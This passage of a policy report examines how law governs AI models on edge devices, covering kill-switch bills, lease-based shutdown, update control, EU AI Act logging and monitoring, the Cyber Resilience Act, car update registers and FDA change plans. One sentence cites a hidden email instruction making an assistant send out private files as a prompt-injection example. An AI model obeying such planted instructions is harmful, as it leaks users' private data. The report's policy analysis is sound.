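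The bill fits cloud services much better than edge devices. It covers companies that offer a model through "a programmatic interface, hosted service, or other similar mechanism", if they earn at least $500 million a year from it and the model cost over $100 million in computing power to develop. That definition probably excludes a developer that only publishes weights for download, but it might include the maker of a phone with a built-in model that apps call through a programming interface. The phone maker would then have to confirm that it had carried out a shutdown order, which it couldn't honestly do for offline phones unless their models ran on leases.

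Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, argue that lawmakers have left it unclear who may trigger a kill switch, what it turns off and when its use is justified. The U.S. House of Representatives bill lets companies object by asking the government to reconsider within 48 hours and later going to court. The model's users get only a notice, and only "to the extent practicable".

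### What the owner stands to lose

An owner is most likely to lose the use of a model because its maker ends support or goes bankrupt, rather than because of tampering or an emergency. A hospital might keep an X-ray unit for 15 years, while the maker supports its model for eight. If the model needs a new lease every month, it will stop a month after the maker closes its renewal server, even if it still works well. The same could happen after one year if the maker goes bankrupt. A lease without an end date, issued before support ends, would prevent this. The maker could then no longer stop the old model, and the hospital would have to accept responsibility for any flaws that nobody will fix.

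Repair can also look like tampering. A replacement camera or circuit board may change the device's measurements or its key, so the device would fail a strict check and not get its next lease. If only the maker can approve the new part, it can set the price of repairs. An operator could avoid these problems by letting independent repairers register parts, and by keeping the device's basic functions running while it checks those parts.

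A different design gives the owner control over updates. *Baseline functionality for security and control of commodity IoT devices* (2018) proposes a "Guardian", a program on the owner's network that looks for updates to each device and decides which to allow. The Guardian checks that an update is genuine and passes it to the device, which accepts the Guardian's approval in place of the manufacturer's signature. A household could accept a security fix and refuse an update that removes a feature.

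The Guardian would protect an owner against a careless or overbearing manufacturer, but not the manufacturer against the owner. A driver who controlled the Guardian could refuse an update that limits where the car's model may operate. Other people's safety is a good reason to let someone else require that update. A writing assistant on a laptop poses far less risk to others. If the laptop failed its checks, the assistant's maker could stop supplying updates and cloud services but leave the local model running.

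## What the law requires of logs, updates and monitoring

The law can set how long a maker must supply updates, what a system must be able to log and when somebody must report a failure. None of the main laws deals specifically with AI models on edge devices. The EU's AI Act comes closest, but as of December 2026 its duties on logs and monitoring don't yet bind anyone in practice.

### The AI Act's postponed duties

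The Act places these duties on high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because of its use, such as in hiring, education or law enforcement, or because it is part of a product that already needs outside safety checks. The hospital's X-ray unit would probably be high-risk for the second reason. A general phone assistant usually meets neither condition, so the duties would not cover the assistant that misread a drug dose.

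The Act also distinguishes the provider, which develops a system and puts its name on it, from the deployer, which uses the system in its work. For the X-ray unit, the manufacturer is the provider and the hospital is the deployer.

The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and a year later for products, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. By October 2026, the standards bodies had published only one of the standards, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the Parliament keeps up to date.

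The Act's chapter on monitoring and incident reports was not postponed and formally began to apply in August 2026, but it has no practical effect yet. According to a 2025 working paper from the Council of the EU, no system counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply, so until then the duties for high-risk systems elsewhere in the Act apply to no one.

Some devices will be exempt from the high-risk requirements even after the new dates. If a manufacturer sells the first X-ray unit of a particular model in July 2028, it can keep selling that model without meeting the requirements unless it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include units sold to public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

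This exemption gives a manufacturer a reason not to update an old model. Retraining the model to detect more collapsed lungs might count as a significant change, and the manufacturer would then have to meet every high-risk requirement at once. The amendments don't specify how much retraining counts as significant.

Cars are mostly outside these duties because the Act leaves them to vehicle law. The 2026 amendments moved machinery into the same group, but the European Commission must add matching requirements to machinery law, including log-keeping and monitoring after sale. Those requirements must apply by 2 August 2028.

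### Logs "under their control"

Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people spot risks and substantial modifications, and help the provider and the deployer monitor the system. The European Commission's *Article 12* lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Logs for these systems must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which inputs produced a match and who checked the result.

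For other systems, the provider has to work out which events are relevant. A change to the X-ray unit's alert threshold should qualify because it could put patients at risk, but the article doesn't mention thresholds. It also doesn't require hash chains or signatures, so a log could contain every required event and still be easy to alter.

Article 19, which the law firm activeMind.legal reproduces, requires the provider to keep these logs for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose calls for it. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for the deployer. Other laws, especially data protection law, can change the period.

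The main limitation in both articles is that the manufacturer and the hospital have to keep logs only "to the extent such logs are under their control". If the X-ray unit stores its log locally and the manufacturer has no access, the hospital has to keep it. If the unit sends a copy to the manufacturer, each has to keep its own copy.

When the user is a private person, the Act may not require anyone to keep a high-risk system's logs, even though the system must be able to record them. Suppose a company sells a high-risk system that runs on customers' own phones and stores its logs there. The company doesn't have to keep the logs because it doesn't control them, and the customer doesn't have to because the Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use.

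Neither article defines control, so it is unclear whether a manufacturer controls logs that it could fetch through a maintenance connection but never has. A company that holds only the hashes of a customer's encrypted log has a better case that it doesn't control the contents. Companies therefore have some freedom to avoid the duty by designing products so that they don't control the logs. This will sometimes be the right design, because keeping a log on the phone also protects the customer's privacy.

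### Monitoring after the sale

The European Commission's *Article 72* requires a provider to "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on a high-risk system's performance throughout its lifetime. The data can come from deployers or other sources, and the effort should be proportionate to the risk. The article makes no exception for a provider whose devices send no data back.

The X-ray manufacturer could meet this duty without collecting patient images. For example, hospitals could send it weekly counts of alerts and missed cases, and each unit could run a fixed set of test images after every update. It is unclear whether that would be enough. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans, which is only three months before the first high-risk rules apply.

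The provider must also report serious incidents, usually within 15 days of becoming aware of one, or 10 days if someone died, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*. The limit is two days for widespread infringements and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. For medical devices, the Act requires reports only of breaches of fundamental rights, since medical device law covers injuries. A provider that can't monitor its devices will usually learn of incidents late, and so start the reporting period late, because it depends on a deployer or a victim to tell it.

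Article 73 also bars the provider from altering the system during an investigation in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the cause, unless it has first told the authorities. An engineer who reloaded the model to see whether the fault went away could break this rule. An automatic update could also destroy evidence, so the manufacturer should be able to pause updates on a single device.

### Security updates under the Cyber Resilience Act

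The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, covers far more edge devices than the AI Act's high-risk rules. It applies to most connected hardware and software sold in the EU, including phones, laptops, doorbells and factory gateways. Cars and medical devices are exempt because they have their own rules.

Most of the law applies from 11 December 2027. From then on, a manufacturer has to fix vulnerabilities without delay and supply free security updates throughout a support period. That period must reflect how long people can expect to use the product and last at least five years, unless the expected use is shorter. A gateway that a factory buys for ten years of service should therefore get about ten years of support. Where technically feasible, the manufacturer has to supply security updates separately from new features, which is difficult when both are in the same set of weights.

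Devices must install security updates automatically by default where that suits the product, but the user must be able to turn this off. Devices must also record security-related activity, such as changes to data or functions, and the user can opt out of this too. An operator worried about the owner can't rely on either the updates or the log, because the owner can lawfully switch off both.

The reporting duty began earlier, on 11 September 2026, and also covers products already on sale. A manufacturer that learns someone is actively exploiting a vulnerability in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours to the designated national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. A fuller notification is due within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The first two deadlines also apply to severe security incidents. The duty is less than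 three months old, so it is too early to judge whether it gets fixes to devices faster.

Two definitions limit what these reports can reveal about AI models. A vulnerability is a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit. If a hidden instruction in an email can make the assistant send out private files, that flaw would probably qualify, but a tendency to misread drug doses would not. Active exploitation means that a malicious actor has used the weakness without the system owner's permission. Drivers who remove a limit on the AI model in their own car have the owner's permission, so the carmaker wouldn't have to report the change even if the law covered cars.

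The European Union confirmed in the 2026 amendments that a high-risk AI system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's security requirements also counts as meeting the AI Act's, as far as the manufacturer's declaration covers them.

UK law requires much less. Its product security rules, in force since 29 April 2024, ban universal default passwords on consumer connected products. They require the manufacturer to publish how people can report a security problem and the date until which it will supply security updates. The rules set no minimum for that period, so a manufacturer can comply with a short one. They require no logs of what a product does, and they exempt most laptops.

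### Cars: a register of every update

UN Regulation No. 156, in force since January 2021, shows that detailed update records are feasible for a large fleet. In countries that apply it, a carmaker needs a certified system for managing software updates before it can get a new type of vehicle approved. The certificate lasts up to three years.

For each update, the carmaker must record its purpose, the cars it is for, whether it is compatible with their last known configuration, and whether it affects anything the authorities approved. If an update does affect something they approved, the carmaker needs their agreement before releasing it. The carmaker must also keep a register of the software versions behind each approved function, with data for checking that nobody has altered the software. An identification number in the car links the car to the register, and an inspector can read the number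 through a standard connection. If an over-the-air update fails, the car must return to the previous version or enter a safe state.

A carmaker could tell from these records which driving model a car should have, but not what the model did on the road. A separate rule, UN Regulation No. 157, requires cars with automated lane keeping to record events such as when the system was switched on and when it prompted the driver to take over.

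Certification shows that a carmaker has a process, but it doesn't show that the carmaker's updates make cars safer. A recall in the US, which doesn't apply the UN rules, illustrates this. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars to add safeguards to Autopilot, its driver assistance system, and sent the fix over the air. The following April, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an inquiry into whether the fix was adequate, after crashes in cars that already had it. A register of installed versions would have listed those cars as repaired. NHTSA also noted that owners had to opt in to part of the fix and that drivers could easily reverse it.

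### Medical devices: approval for changes in advance

A regulator may have to review a significant change to a medical device's model before patients can benefit from it. In December 2022, the US Congress let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approve planned changes in advance. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan with its device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without a new application.

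The FDA's AI guidance, finalised in December 2024, recommends that a plan have three parts. The first describes the planned changes. The second sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and deliver the update. The third weighs the benefits and risks of the changes. For the X-ray unit, a plan might allow the manufacturer to retrain the model on images from a new detector, but to release it only if it finds at least as many collapsed lungs as the current model on every detector already in use.

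This addresses a weakness of signatures and version counters, which can't detect when a corrected model has become worse at something else. The manufacturer has to commit to its tests before it knows the results, and it keeps the records in its quality system, where FDA inspectors can examine them. Under the guidance, the manufacturer should also say whether every device will get the same change or each site will get its own. Separate changes could suit each hospital's patients better, but the manufacturer would then need a reference value and test results for every site.

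There is little evidence that the plans improve safety, partly because manufacturers don't have to publish those test results. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic et al., 2025) studied adverse event reports for about 950 AI devices and concluded that the FDA's general system for detecting harm after sale was insufficient for assessing their safety. Even if a plan specifies good tests before release, the manufacturer still has to find out what happens in hospitals afterwards.

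### Who must do what

| Regime | Logs | Updates | Reports | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Provider builds in logging. Provider and deployer keep the logs they control for at least six months | Provider must correct a system that breaks the rules, but has no fixed support period | Provider reports serious incidents, usually within 15 days. Deployer informs the provider and authorities | No practical effect until December 2027 for listed uses and August 2028 for products |
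| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturer builds in security logging, which the user can turn off | Manufacturer supplies security updates, normally for at least five years | Manufacturer gives a first warning of exploited vulnerabilities within 24 hours | Reporting in force since September 2026, most other duties from December 2027 |
| UK product security rules | No duty to log what the product does | Manufacturer states how long updates will last | Manufacturer reports its own failures to comply | In force since April 2024 |
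| UN Regulation No. 156 | Carmaker records software versions and updates | Carmaker must deliver updates safely | Carmaker tells the approval authority about changes that affect approval | In force since January 2021 where countries apply it |
| US FDA rules | Manufacturer records changes and tests | Manufacturer patches connected devices and may use a plan for model changes | Manufacturer reports deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions, usually within 30 days | In force, though change plans are voluntary |

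Every row applies only to companies that sell the product or use it professionally. Someone who downloads open weights and runs them for personal use has no duty under these rules to log, update or report anything. The AI Act exempts personal use, and it also exempts most free and open-source AI systems unless they are high-risk or fall under its bans or transparency rules, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. The Cyber Resilience Act does not cover open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. A company that runs the same weights to screen job applicants would have duties under the AI Act from December 2027.

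The developer of the weights may still have some duties. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned releasing systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, if the provider intended that use or failed to take reasonable precautions against it. The European Union suggests that providers who keep control through a platform or web interface could track misuse. For other releases, including open-source ones, it expects only corrective measures that are reasonable for that type of release.

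Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must also track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. When one of those models runs on someone else's laptop, the developer will learn of an incident only if the owner, a victim or a researcher reports it.
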